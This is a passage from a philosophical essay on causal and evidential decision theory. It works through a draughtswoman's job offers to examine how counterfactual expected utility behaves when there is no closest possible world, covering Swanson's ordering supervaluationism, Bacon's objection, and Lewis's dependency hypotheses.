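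Joyce and the philosopher Howard Sobel used a more flexible kind of imaging. As Gallow explains, their imaging function takes a world and an act and returns a probability distribution over worlds where the agent performs the act. They interpret these probabilities as the chances that various things would happen. The definition doesn't rely on a closest world, so it still yields a probability function when there isn't one, though it is hard to say which function that should be.

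Joyce gives only limits on the probability of S after imaging. It must be at least the chance that the agent expects S would have if she performed the act, and at most one minus the chance that she expects not-S would have. In the draughtswoman's case, suppose the chance of S is one in worlds where the digit is odd and zero where it is even. Then there is no particular chance that S would have had, so Joyce's limits are zero and one, and the job could be worth anything from $2 to $10. That is at least the right range, and Swanson's method for doing without closest worlds also suggests an interval.

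### Conditioning on the act

Evidential decision theory can evaluate "longer than an inch" because it uses only the probability of each payment given that the line is longer than an inch. That probability doesn't depend on which worlds are most similar to ours.

Suppose the draughtswoman thinks that she might take the job after all, and that if she does, the excess is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a tenth of an inch. In the range from a hundredth to a tenth of an inch, the first non-zero digit is equally likely to be any of the nine digits from 1 to 9, and five of these are odd. The same is true from a thousandth to a hundredth, and so on down. So the probability of an odd digit is 5/9, and the value of the job is:

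5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 2 = 6.44

The payments still alternate without end as the length approaches an inch. But the ranges where they alternate shrink, so the later ones contribute less and less to the total. Adding 100 to every utility raises the value by 100, to 106.44, because the weights add up to one. The value is also the same whether we divide the outcomes by pay, by digit or by exact length.

The disadvantage is that evidence can be a poor guide to what an act would bring about. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses the example of a Rolex. If I learn that I own one, I should become more confident that I am rich, but if I buy one, I become poorer.

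*Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco 2024) gives a case where one can calculate the difference. Coins A and B come from the same factory. Either each has a 0.9 chance of landing heads or each has a 0.1 chance, and you consider these two possibilities equally likely. The tosses don't influence each other. What is the probability that B lands heads if A does?

- The conditional probability is (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.82.
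- The philosopher Brian Skyrms's proposal for counterfactuals is to average the chance that B lands heads given that A does: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The first figure is higher because a toss of A that lands heads is evidence that the factory's coins favour heads. If you simply place coin A heads up, you learn nothing about the bias. Fusco describes a combination of bets that loses $39.65 if both coins are heads and wins $59.35 if A is heads and B is tails. The combination is worth an average of $9.85 to someone who places A heads up and −$21.83 to someone who learns that A landed heads when tossed.

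Fusco derives both causal and evidential expected utility from a single formula, in which the agent's move changes the chances. For the same bet, the formula gives causal expected utility if the agent's move is to perform the act, as when you place the coin heads up. It gives evidential expected utility if the agent makes no such move and lets events take their course, as when nature tosses the coin.

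### Acts with a probability of zero

Conditional probability has its own difficulty, because calculating P(S | A) means dividing by P(A), so it is undefined when P(A) is zero. This happens if A is "the draughtswoman takes the job" and she is certain that she won't. It also happens with continuous quantities. If her probability is spread smoothly over a range of lengths, each exact length has a probability of zero, so P(S | A) is undefined when A is "the line is exactly 1.05 inches long". Causal decision theory may have less trouble with this antecedent, because among worlds that differ only in the length of the line, there is a closest one where it is 1.05 inches.

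*Probability and Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1970) extended the probability calculus to cover conditions with a probability of zero, but its users still have to decide what the probabilities should be. A natural method is to condition on a series of positive-probability events that shrink towards A, and see what value the resulting conditional probabilities approach. For a line of exactly 1.05 inches, one could use lengths within a hundredth of an inch of 1.05, then within a thousandth, and so on.

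Different series can shrink to the same event and give different answers, a problem probability theorists call the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose the draughtswoman draws two lines, each longer than an inch. The amounts by which they exceed an inch are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to one inch. If these excesses are exactly equal, a client will pay her $10 if they are more than half an inch and $2 if they are half an inch or less. How much is it worth to her to make them exactly equal?

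1. She could condition on the excesses being within a thousandth of an inch of each other, then within a ten-thousandth, and so on. Large and small excesses remain equally likely, so the probability of $10 approaches 1/2 and the value approaches 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
2. She could condition on the excesses being within 1 per cent of each other, then within 0.1 per cent, and so on. A margin of 1 per cent is wider when the excess is larger, so this method favours larger excesses. The probability of $10 approaches 3/4, and the value approaches 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

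If the alternative were worth $7, she would have to decline under the first method and accept under the second. The event "the excesses are exactly equal" doesn't determine which method to use.

This problem is real but easier to avoid than limit failure. Nobody can draw two lines of exactly equal length at will. The draughtswoman can try to make them equal, and if her trying has positive probability, she can condition on it directly. Limit failure, however, arises for causal decision theory even with an ordinary act she could be hired to do, such as drawing a line longer than an inch.

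### The collapse lemma

The contrast between the two theories is less stable than it looks. Besides the probability of S given A and the probability that S would obtain if A were true, there is the probability that an agent would give to that same counterfactual after learning that she had done A. Fusco revived a result from Gibbard and Harper's paper which shows that, on standard assumptions, this last probability is always equal to P(S | A). Fusco calls it the collapse lemma. The proof is short:

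1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A □→ S | A) is P((A □→ S) & A) divided by P(A).
2. By centering, if A is true, A □→ S is true if and only if S is.
3. "(A □→ S) & A" is therefore true in exactly the same worlds as "S & A", and the two have the same probability.
4. So P(A □→ S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A), which is P(S | A).

Gibbard and Harper assumed conditional excluded middle, but Fusco points out that the lemma doesn't need it, since the strong version of centering is enough. The unconditional weights add up to 1 because of conditional excluded middle.

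The lemma matters because of Andy Egan's 2007 objection to causal decision theory. Mary is considering whether to shoot a dictator, and wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She may have a brain lesion that causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim, but she is fairly confident that her aim is good and doubts that she will shoot. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.05 to shooting. The probability of the lesion is 0.9 if she shoots and 0.1 if she doesn't, and she would hit him only if she did not have it. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0.

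The probability that she would hit him if she shot is the probability that she has no lesion, which is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. So shooting has an expected utility of 0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 10 = 7.2, and according to causal decision theory she should shoot. But once she learns that she is shooting, the probability falls to 0.1 and the expected utility to −8. Egan argued that she should use the probabilities she expects to have after acting, and so should not shoot.

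Egan also accepted that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The collapse lemma makes this view hard to combine with Egan's advice. It implies that someone who follows that advice in Newcomb's problem must give a probability of 0.99 to the money being in the box if she takes only that box, and 0.01 if she takes both. She will therefore take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. Fusco concludes that the apparent middle position is evidential decision theory under another description.

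Lewis replaced counterfactuals about outcomes with counterfactuals about their chances, such as "if I flipped this coin, the chance of heads would be 0.5". Fusco shows that the collapse recurs in this version. A causal decision theorist can respond that Egan's argument is just another form of the evidential one, which causal decision theorists have already rejected. Fusco prefers to deny that people should update on chance counterfactuals in the usual way. Suppose an agent gives S a probability of zero but is certain that if she did A, the chance of S would be 0.1. After doing A, she should presumably give S a probability of 0.1. But conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, so some other rule must govern what she should believe after acting.

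The proof also shows where the evidential and causal theories disagree. The probability of A □→ S is an average over two kinds of world:

P(A □→ S) = P(A) × P(S | A) + P(not-A) × P(A □→ S | not-A)

The first term contains only the evidential probability, so any difference between the theories must come from worlds where the agent does not do A. These are also the only worlds where centering doesn't supply a closest A-world. In the Newcomb example, the probability that the money would be there if she took one box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the second term accounts for the whole correction from 0.99 to 0.5.

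For the draughtswoman, the second term is zero, because if she turns the job down there is no closest world where she takes it. If she gives a probability of p to taking it, the weights in Stalnaker's formula add up to p, and the expected utility of the job is p × 6.44. It was zero earlier only because she was certain that she would decline. If she is offered $1 to decline, taking the job has the higher expected utility when p is more than about 0.16, and declining does when p is less. Under this formula, her confidence that she will take the job therefore counts as a reason to take it, and her doubt as a reason to decline, although the job pays at least $2 in either case.

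Egan's advice would remove this dependence on p. Conditional on her taking the job, the weights are 5/9 and 4/9, which add up to one, and the job is worth $6.44. But she would then be using evidential decision theory, and would have to take one box in Newcomb's problem. To take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and still value the job sensibly, she needs a way to assess acts she does not perform that doesn't require a closest world.

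## Swanson's repair: what holds in all close enough worlds

The draughtswoman wants to know what the job would be worth if she took it, although she will turn it down and there is no closest world where she takes it. Eric Swanson proposed a way to answer such questions in a 2012 paper, *Conditional Excluded Middle without the Limit Assumption*. He keeps Stalnaker's idea that a counterfactual is about one selected world, and the expected utility formula that goes with it, but changes the standard for accepting a claim about the formula's result. His proposal extends supervaluation, which Stalnaker had already used for cases where several worlds tie for closest.

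### Why ordinary supervaluation handles only ties

Philosophers often use supervaluation for vague words. The way people use "tall" doesn't settle exactly how tall someone must be to count as tall, so many cut-offs are reasonable, and each gives an admissible interpretation of the word. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every admissible interpretation and superfalse if it is false on every one. If Tom is five feet eleven, "Tom is tall" may be neither, because some reasonable cut-offs are below his height and others above it. But "Tom is tall or he isn't" is supertrue, since every cut-off makes him either tall or not tall.

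Stalnaker's reply about Bizet and Verdi works the same way, with selection functions in place of cut-offs, and so conditional excluded middle survives ties.

To be admissible, however, a selection function must never pick an A-world when a closer one is available. If A is "the line is longer than an inch", every function breaks this rule, because a world where the line is slightly shorter but still over an inch is always closer. Stalnaker recognized that if the limit assumption failed, there would be "too few candidates to be the selection function rather than too many" (quoted in Swanson, *Ordering Supervaluationism, Counterpart Theory, and Ersatz Fundamentality*). And if there are no admissible interpretations, every sentence is trivially true on all of them, which is the same problem that the simple rule had.

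One could relax the rule and admit some imperfect selections. If we admitted all of them, we could no longer say that the line would have been under two inches long had it been longer than an inch, because some selections pick a three-inch line. Context could instead supply a cut-off, such as 1.1 inches, and we would admit every selection at least that close. Swanson objects that this relies heavily on context, and that in some examples no single cut-off gives all the right answers. With the cut-off at 1.1 inches, we can say that the line would have been under 1.2 inches long but not that it would have been under 1.01, although the similarity ordering supports both claims equally well.

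### Ranking the interpretations

Swanson's method, ordering supervaluationism, doesn't choose a cut-off. It requires only that each claim has one, and different claims may have different ones.

In the line example, each interpretation picks a world where the line has a particular length, and one interpretation is better than another if its world is closer to the actual one. We accept a claim if it is true on some interpretation and on every other interpretation at least as good as that one. Swanson calls such a claim "ordering supertrue". We reject a claim if we accept its negation.

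We can accept that the line would have been under two inches long, using the 1.5-inch interpretation as the bound, and that it would have been under 1.01 inches long, using the 1.005-inch interpretation. We reject the claim that it would have been exactly 1.1 inches long, because this is false on every interpretation that picks a shorter line than that. We neither accept nor reject the claim that the first non-zero digit of the excess would have been odd, because its truth value keeps changing as the interpretations pick shorter lines.

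When all worlds are comparable, we accept a simple counterfactual exactly when Lewis's condition makes it true. A □→ B is true on an interpretation if B is true at the A-world that interpretation picks. We therefore accept A □→ B if B is true at some A-world and at every A-world at least as close. That A-world is then closer than every A-world where B is false, as Lewis requires. The same reasoning works in reverse.

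The two theories disagree about sentences built from counterfactuals. On each interpretation, B is either true or false at the selected world, so either A □→ B or A □→ not-B is true. We therefore always accept that one of them is true, even when we can't accept either one individually. For Lewis, the disjunction of the two counterfactuals is false when neither is true. The table compares the theories when the draughtswoman's job pays $10 for an odd digit and $2 for an even one.

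| Claim about her drawing a line longer than an inch | Lewis's condition | Swanson's method |
|---|---|---|
| If she did, it would be under two inches long | true | accept |
| If she did, it would be exactly 1.1 inches long | false | reject |
| If she did, she would earn $10 | false | neither |
| If she did, she would earn $10 or $2 | true | accept |
| Either she would earn $10 if she did, or she would earn $2 if she did | false | accept |

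In the 2014 paper, Swanson recommends the method for any theory that depends on picking out whatever is best or most similar. One is Lewis's theory of counterparts, on which what is true of a person in another world depends on who most resembles them there. Suppose that Al's height in millimetres is a rational number, and that some world contains an endless series of near-doubles of Al. The first is 1 mm shorter than Al, the second 1/√2 mm shorter, the third 1/√3 mm shorter, and so on. Each double resembles Al more closely than the one before, so Lewis's theory gives Al no counterpart in that world and no account of what Al is like there. Yet it seems right that Al is at most half a millimetre shorter there. Swanson's method lets us accept this, because it is true of every double from the fourth onwards. We can also accept that Al's height there is either rational or irrational, but we can't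 say which, because doubles of both kinds keep appearing however far along the series we go.

Swanson grants that adding a condition like Lewis's to the theory of counterparts would give the same results. But one would then have to do the same for theories of laws of nature, theories of interpretation and all the rest. Decision theory illustrates the advantage of Swanson's repair well, since one can leave the expected-utility formula as it is.

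### Bounds when some worlds are not comparable

A single interpretation may not be enough for a bound when some interpretations are not comparable. In the earlier example of the black one-inch line, nothing settles how to weigh colour against length. Suppose the antecedent is "the line is either red and an inch long or black and longer than an inch". The interpretation that picks the red line is not comparable with any that picks a longer black one. If the red interpretation were a bound by itself, we would have to accept that the line would have been red, and if the 1.1-inch black one were, that it would have been black.

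Swanson's definition prevents this by requiring a bound to cover every route to better interpretations. A chain is a set of interpretations in which any two are comparable, and it is maximal if no other interpretation can be added. A bound is a set that contains at least one member of every maximal chain, which mathematicians call a cutset. We accept a claim if there is a bound such that the claim is true on every interpretation at least as good as some member of it. The example has two maximal chains, one containing only the red line and the other containing all the longer black lines. The red line and the 1.1-inch black line together form a bound, so we can accept that the line would have been either red or no longer than 1.1 inches, but not that it would have been red. If all interpretations are comparable, there is only one maximal chain, so a single interpretation is enough to form a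 bound.

(The 2014 paper words the last step differently. An interpretation must also be at least as good as every member of the bound with which it is comparable. Taken literally, that lets in far too much. The whole endless sequence of lengths counts as a bound, no interpretation is at least as good as every member of it, and so we would trivially accept everything.)

Swanson argues for cutsets in an earlier paper, *On the Treatment of Incomparability in Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics*, using the example of John and Karen, who think that every additional child makes the world better but that they may have only finitely many. They will have only boys unless they choose an operation that would let them conceive one girl and then leave them infertile. Like Kim, who could marry or keep finding new lovers, they can either stop at a world that nothing improves on, by having a girl,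 or keep improving the world one boy at a time. On Kratzer's rule, they must have a girl. Yet if they were obliged to stop at any particular number of children, they would not have to have a girl. It is very odd that removing the limit should create a duty to have one. Cutsets avoid this result because the worlds with only boys form a maximal chain, and a set of worlds with girls contains no member of that chain.

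Swanson's cutset test is therefore stricter than Lewis's general condition, which has the same form as Kratzer's rule. Any counterfactual that passes Swanson's test also meets Lewis's condition, since every A-world belongs to some maximal chain and the cutset has a member in every maximal chain. But some counterfactuals meet Lewis's condition and fail Swanson's test.

Cutsets also work better than supervaluating over every way of filling in the missing comparisons. In another of Swanson's examples, the actual universe has a first year but no last one. A world whose universe matches two consecutive years of ours is closer than a world that matches only one of those years, and no other worlds are comparable. It seems right that if the universe had lasted one year or two, it would have lasted two. But some ways of filling in the comparisons alternate endlessly between one-year and two-year universes,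 so this counterfactual isn't true on all of them. Swanson's method lets us accept it because the two-year worlds form a cutset.

### Three verdicts on expected utility

With Lewis's condition, the weights in Stalnaker's formula could add up to zero. On each of Swanson's interpretations, they add up to one, because the interpretation picks one A-world for each world the agent thinks possible, and exactly one of the states obtains in that A-world. So u(A) is a definite number on each interpretation. The number may differ between interpretations, and we accept whatever is true of u(A) on all the good enough ones.

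Swanson (2012) gives three examples. In the first we accept that u(A) is 10, in the second that it is 2 or 10, and in the third that it is at least 2.25 but below 3. We can get all three verdicts by varying the terms of the draughtswoman's job. Let A again be "she draws a line longer than an inch", and suppose that she is certain she will draw a line exactly an inch long, that dollars measure utility, and that only length affects closeness.

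First, suppose the job pays $10 if the line is no longer than an inch and a half, and $4 if it is longer. There is no closest A-world, but every interpretation that picks a line of 1.5 inches or less gives u(A) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. With the 1.5-inch interpretation as the bound, we accept that u(A) is 10. Dividing the outcomes by pay or by exact length gives the same result, since each interpretation gives one outcome all the weight. This removes Cantwell's worry about how finely to divide them.

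Suppose the job now pays $10 for an odd digit and $2 for an even one. An interpretation that picks an excess of 0.03 inches gives u(A) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 10, one that picks 0.02 gives u(A) = 0 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 2, and the two results alternate without end. We therefore accept that u(A) is 2 or 10, but neither that it is 2 nor that it is 10. This is less precise than one might want, but much better than a value of zero. On every interpretation, the job is worth more than the $1 she would get for declining, so she should take the job. Adding 100 to every utility raises the job's two possible values to 102 and 110 and the value of declining to 101, so the job is still better.

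For the third verdict, suppose the job pays $3, less $2 for every inch of excess. An excess of one inch earns $1, half an inch earns $2, and a quarter of an inch earns $2.50. The payments approach $3 as the excess shrinks but never reach it. An excess of three-eighths of an inch earns $2.25, and any smaller excess earns more, so we accept that u(A) is at least 2.25 and below 3. Starting from a smaller excess would give a lower bound closer to 3.

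### Why the method applies to the total

Applying the method to each probability before calculating the expected utility fails in the second example, though it might seem more natural. If the weight on $10 is the probability that we can accept "she would earn $10 if she drew such a line", it is zero, because we can't accept that counterfactual. The weight on $2 is also zero, so the job is again worth nothing.

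Alternatively, we could accept that the weight on $10 is 0 or 1, and that the weight on $2 is 0 or 1. Both claims are correct, but they leave out that one weight is 1 exactly when the other is 0. They therefore allow totals of 0, 2, 10 and 12, although every interpretation gives either 2 or 10. To keep the connection between the weights, we have to finish the calculation on each interpretation before asking what the good interpretations have in common.

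The same procedure works for an agent who is unsure whether there is a limit failure. When the draughtswoman was 90 per cent confident that lengths come in tiny steps, Lewis's condition made the job worth $9. On some of Swanson's interpretations the job is worth 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $10 = $10, and on others it is worth 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $2 = $9.20, so it is worth more than $9 on all of them.

Gallow's distinction between conditional excluded middle and counterfactual determinacy explains why the order of the steps matters. Conditional excluded middle is the principle that "A □→ O or A □→ not-O" must be true, and counterfactual determinacy is the principle that one of the two disjuncts must be true. These are equivalent in classical semantics, but on a supervaluationist theory the disjunction can be necessarily true even when neither disjunct is possibly true. Swanson's method gives us conditional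 excluded middle without determinacy. If we applied the formula to supertruth, we would get weights of zero again, as with Gallow's $100 bet. We avoid this by applying the formula within each interpretation, where determinacy does hold.

### Which choices does it settle?

Suppose the draughtswoman can choose between the job, which pays either $10 or $2, and other work that pays a certain $5. On some interpretations the job is better by $5, on others it is worse by $3, and the two kinds keep alternating without end. We can accept that one option is better than the other, but we can't accept that the job is better, and we can't accept that the other work is better, so the method doesn't determine which she should choose. She can't weigh the interpretations by counting them, because there are infinitely many of each kind, and the method assigns them no probabilities.

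The lack of a verdict is perhaps right here, since similarity doesn't favour one payment over the other, but the draughtswoman still has to answer the client.

She does better with the job whose payments approach $3. She should take it over a sure $2.90, because it is worth more than $2.90 on every interpretation that picks an excess of less than a twentieth of an inch. By the same reasoning, she should take it over any sure sum below $3. She should decline it for a sure $3, because it is worth less than $3 on every interpretation.

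Suppose a second client offers $11 for an odd digit and $3 for an even one, a dollar more than the first client for any given line. She should obviously prefer the second client. But an interpretation picks one world where she works for the first client and another where she works for the second, and some interpretations pick an odd digit for the first and an even digit for the second. She then earns $10 from the first client and $3 from the second. Such interpretations exist however close we require the selected worlds to be, so we can't accept that the second job is better. To get the right answer, we need a reason to exclude interpretations that pick different line lengths for the two jobs. Similarity to the actual world doesn't provide one, because it applies to each selected world separately.

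### Accepted claims that cannot all be true

On Lewis's theory, each of infinitely many claims can be such that it would be true if A were true, even though the claims can't all be true together. That is strange, but the conflict arises only under a supposition. Bacon objects that on Swanson's theory it also arises among claims we accept outright, even if none of them contains an "if". Suppose there is an endless sequence of better and better interpretations, and that the first claim on an infinite list is true from the first interpretation on, the second only from the second on, and so on. We accept every claim on the list, because each is true from some interpretation on. But no interpretation makes them all true, so we must reject their conjunction. Swanson's theory therefore violates a rule of ordinary infinitary logic, which allows us to infer a conjunction from all of its parts. Bacon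 thinks this greatly reduces the theory's interest.

The objection extends to the job whose payments approach $3, although Bacon does not apply it to expected utility. We accept that u(A) is below 3. For every positive whole number n, we also accept that u(A) is above 3 − 1/n, since this is true on every interpretation that picks an excess smaller than 1/(2n) inches. However, no number is below 3 and above 3 − 1/n for every n. We also accept that u(A) is some number, but for each particular number, we reject the claim that u(A) is that number.

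Any finite set of these claims is consistent, so the draughtswoman will not contradict herself when she compares the job with a few other offers. Even her complete ranking is coherent, with the job below $3 and above every smaller sum. But her preferences about gambles violate the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if she prefers $3 to the job and the job to nothing, she must prefer some gamble between $3 and nothing to the job. A gamble that pays $3 with a probability of 0.999999 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 2.999997, so she should prefer the job. The same is true of any gamble between $3 and nothing that she isn't certain to win, yet she should prefer a certain $3 to the job. It is as though the job were worth infinitesimally less than $3. Bacon makes a similar remark about Benardete's walker, who on one view seems to travel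 an infinitesimal distance.

Swanson discusses inferences of this kind in the 2014 paper and counts their failure as a strength of the repair. In the example, one world contains a single endless universe, U, and another contains a series of universes lasting one year, two years, three years and so on, each matching the opening years of U. For each n, it seems right to say that U includes year n in the second world, because all but the shortest universes there do. But it seems wrong to say that U includes every year there, because none of those universes is endless. Swanson infers that we should be able to accept each claim about a particular year without accepting the claim about every year, although the former jointly entail the latter.

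This is a persuasive defence of rejecting the conjunction, since nobody wants to conclude that the job is worth an impossible amount. It is a less persuasive defence of accepting all the premises, but Swanson can ask which one we should give up instead. The job pays less than $3 in every world, so "u(A) is below 3" is hard to deny. If we deny, for some n, that u(A) is above 3 − 1/n, we need to say where the denials begin, which requires the kind of arbitrary cut-off that the method was meant to avoid.

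*Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) draws a distinction that suggests a further reply. An argument is globally valid if its conclusion is true on all interpretations whenever its premises are all true on all interpretations. It is locally valid if its conclusion is true on every interpretation that makes all its premises true. Inferring an infinite conjunction from its parts is still locally valid on Swanson's theory, because no interpretation makes all the parts true and the conjunction false. So the meaning of "and" hasn't changed. But in ordinary supervaluation, a locally valid argument with supertrue premises always has a supertrue conclusion, however many premises there are. With Swanson's bounds, this is guaranteed only for finitely many premises, because there may be no interpretation beyond all of infinitely many bounds. The reply shows that the logic is less revisionary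 than Bacon's objection suggests, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that people want from valid arguments.

For inferences that seem worth saving, Swanson suggests something like Stalnaker's notion of a reasonable inference, which can be good to make in a particular conversation without being valid. Swanson also stresses that the method is optional, and that someone may use it for one theory but not another. The method gives the same results as ordinary supervaluation except when no interpretation is best or tied for best, so Bacon's inconsistencies arise only in that case.

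The rival views also have problems when infinitely many claims are involved, such as the incompleteness that Kocurek found in one version of Stalnaker's theory. Bacon's own comparison is with a theory that keeps conditional excluded middle by using an ultrafilter, which specifies everything that would be so if A were and includes exactly one of B and not-B for every B. The rule for infinite conjunctions then holds outside suppositions, and inconsistent collections occur only within them. For the job that pays $10 or $2, an ultrafilter must include either "she earns $10" or "she earns $2". The draughtswoman would then have an answer when someone offers her a sure $5, but it would be arbitrary, because closeness does not determine which of the two the ultrafilter includes.

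Swanson's method also inherits any flaws in the ordering of worlds. Suppose the draughtswoman knows from experience that when she draws a line longer than an inch, the excess is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to a tenth of an inch. The average excess is a twentieth of an inch, so the job that pays $3 minus $2 per inch of excess would earn her $2.90 on average. If she is offered a sure $2.95 instead, Swanson's method still ranks the job higher, because the job pays more than $2.95 in every world where the excess is less than a fortieth of an inch. She would earn five cents less on average by following this advice, because the method wrongly treats the most similar worlds as a guide to how her hand would move.

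## Decision rules that do without a closest world

The draughtswoman knows from experience how far her lines tend to run over an inch. She can use this knowledge directly if she sorts the possibilities by what causes what or asks what chances her act would produce. Someone who wants to keep the idea of closeness can instead replace the closest world with a set of propositions.

Two of her earlier jobs will serve as tests. The *digit job* pays $10 for an odd digit and $2 for an even one. The *sliding job* pays $3, minus $2 for every inch of excess. Given how her hand moves, she earns an average of $6.44 from the digit job and $2.90 from the sliding job.

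### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

The formula that Lewis proposed in 1981 doesn't mention counterfactuals:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. Exactly one of these hypotheses is true, and she has no influence over which. V(A & K) is the average value of the worlds where she does A and K is true, weighted by their probabilities given A and K. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that, whatever she does, the opaque box contains $1 million or that it is empty. Under each hypothesis, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

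Suppose the guide on the draughtswoman's board may be loose. If it is tight, the excess is equally likely to be anywhere up to a tenth of an inch, and if it is loose, anywhere up to two tenths. Every excess between one tenth and two tenths has 1 as its first non-zero digit, so a loose guide makes that digit more likely to be odd.

| | Tight guide | Loose guide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an odd digit | 5/9 | 7/9 |
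| Value of the digit job | $6.44 | $8.22 |
| Value of the sliding job | $2.90 | $2.80 |

If she assigns probability 3/4 to the guide being tight, the digit job is worth 3/4 × 6.44 + 1/4 × 8.22 = $6.89, and the sliding job is worth about $2.88. She should therefore take a sure $2.95 over the sliding job, whereas under Swanson's method she should choose the job.

Lewis's rule is still causal. Suppose she tends to accept such jobs on days when the guide is loose, so that learning she had accepted would raise her probability that it is loose from 1/4 to 3/4. Evidential decision theory would then value the digit job at $7.78, but Lewis's rule keeps the value at $6.89 because accepting the job doesn't loosen the guide.

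These verdicts are sensible, but we assumed in the example that we know what the hypotheses are. If we need closest worlds to specify them, the rule still relies on closest worlds, just implicitly.

### What a dependency hypothesis contains

Gallow argues that causal decision theory has relied on counterfactuals all along. He is responding to Brian Hedden, who in 2023 defended "counterfactual decision theory" as a different and better theory. In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will deflect the other one and break the window itself. A theory that judged acts by their effects might count the broken window in favor of throwing. Gallow replies that the "causal" in causal decision theory refers to influence. The window breaks whether or not you throw, so you have no influence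 over whether it breaks, and causal decision theory recommends not throwing because that saves effort.

On this account, the main versions of the theory differ in how much they assume is settled about acts the agent doesn't perform. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume that there is a particular outcome each act would have. Lewis and Skyrms assume only that there are particular chances each act would give to the outcomes, and Sobel and Joyce don't assume even that. Gallow proves that the formulas all agree if there is a particular outcome each act would have and outcomes include everything the agent cares about.

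For Lewis, a dependency hypothesis is a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, of the form "if I did A, the chances would be such-and-such". Such counterfactuals can be true despite limit failure. Suppose the guide is tight, and that in every world where the draughtswoman takes the digit job with a tight guide, the chance of an odd digit is 5/9 when she starts to draw. Then "if she took the job, the chance would be 5/9" is true on Lewis's condition, although there is no closest world where she takes it. The example of the rod that would be too long for its slot works the same way, since the consequent holds in all the relevant worlds.

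But the chances can alternate too. Suppose she uses a machine with a dial that fixes the length exactly, and the act is "turn the dial past one inch". The chance of an odd digit is 1 at some settings and 0 at others, and both kinds of setting occur arbitrarily close to one inch. So there is no value that the chance of an odd digit would have had if she had turned the dial past one inch, and no list of Lewis's kind is true. The probabilities of the hypotheses then do not add up to one, just as the weights in Stalnaker's formula did not.

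Lewis may have had a similar worry. He adopted the view that such lists capture every dependency hypothesis "not without misgivings", and noted that it committed him to a special case of conditional excluded middle. Gallow takes this commitment to explain Lewis's misgivings.

Hedden suggests using hypotheses about whatever is counterfactually independent of the agent's choice. As Gallow reconstructs this, the hypothesis true at a world is the strongest proposition that would be true there whatever the agent did. When the limit assumption fails, there may be no strongest such proposition. Suppose the draughtswoman declines the job and draws a line exactly an inch long. For each n, consider the proposition that she either declines and draws a one-inch line, or accepts and draws a line longer than an inch but under 1 + 1/n inches. On Lewis's condition, each of these propositions would be true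 whatever she did. But their conjunction implies that she declines, which would be false if she accepted.

### The letters between Lewis and Rabinowicz

Lewis also suggested that dependency hypotheses are classes of worlds with the same *tendencies*, Sobel's term for the chances, at a given world, of what would happen if the agent performed each act. A function that assigns these tendencies is a kind of imaging function, so the worlds in a class image alike.

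Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, published parts of a correspondence with Lewis from 1982 about whether this works. Rabinowicz had shown that it causes trouble if tendencies are centered, meaning that a world where the agent does A gives itself a tendency of 100 per cent on the supposition of A. Consider a fair coin:

- In a world where someone tosses it and it lands heads, the tendency towards heads, given a toss, is 100 per cent.
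- In a world where someone tosses it and it lands tails, that tendency is zero.
- In a world where nobody tosses it, the tendency is 50 per cent.

The world without a toss is therefore in a different class from every world with a toss. If K is its class, "someone tosses the coin and K" is impossible, so V(toss & K) is undefined. More generally, Rabinowicz proves that if tendencies are centered and "A & K" is possible, then K gives one particular world a tendency of 100 per cent, supposing A.

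Limit failure produces the same result without any coins. If tendencies always point to the closest world where the draughtswoman takes the digit job, a world where she takes it points to itself, and a world where she declines points nowhere. These worlds can't be in the same class, so if K is the class of a world where she declines, K contains no world where she accepts. Grouping worlds by how they image does not help if imaging needs a closest world. The difficulty doesn't arise in Lewis's formal treatment, because he assumed for simplicity that there are only finitely many worlds.

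Lewis replied that tendencies are not centered, although counterfactuals are. He held that if a fair coin is about to be tossed and will land heads, then it would land heads if tossed, but it also has a 50 per cent tendency to land tails. Rabinowicz still thinks this rules out a view that Sobel had considered reasonable, on which tendencies are centered but not always all-or-nothing.

Lewis's reply does, however, work for limit failure. A world where the draughtswoman draws a 1.03-inch line can now have the same tendencies as a world where she declines, since in both the chance of an odd digit, given that she takes the job, is 5/9. "She takes the job and K" is therefore possible, and V has a value. The drawback is that K is now about chances rather than similarity.

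Skyrms instead uses hypotheses that specify the factors outside the agent's influence that are causally relevant to the outcome, such as whether the guide is loose. These hypotheses don't mention counterfactuals, but they require an independent account of what the agent can influence, which might come from a causal model.

At least the agent doesn't have to worry about how finely she divides the hypotheses. Lewis points out in his letter that adding details she doesn't care about makes no difference to the result. Gallow proves something similar for any two sets of hypotheses where one subdivides the other, provided that each hypothesis, together with an act, fixes the chances, and that the agent's beliefs follow those chances.

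### When the agent is certain, or has a hunch

The main problem with Lewis's rule comes from the conditional probabilities inside V. If the draughtswoman is certain that she will decline, the probability of "she accepts and K" is zero, and she can't divide by it. Lewis has to assume that agents are never certain of such things, and he defends this by calling absolute certainty a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what". Avoiding such certainty may be good advice, but it would be strange if an agent had to doubt her own decision before she could say what the alternative was worth.

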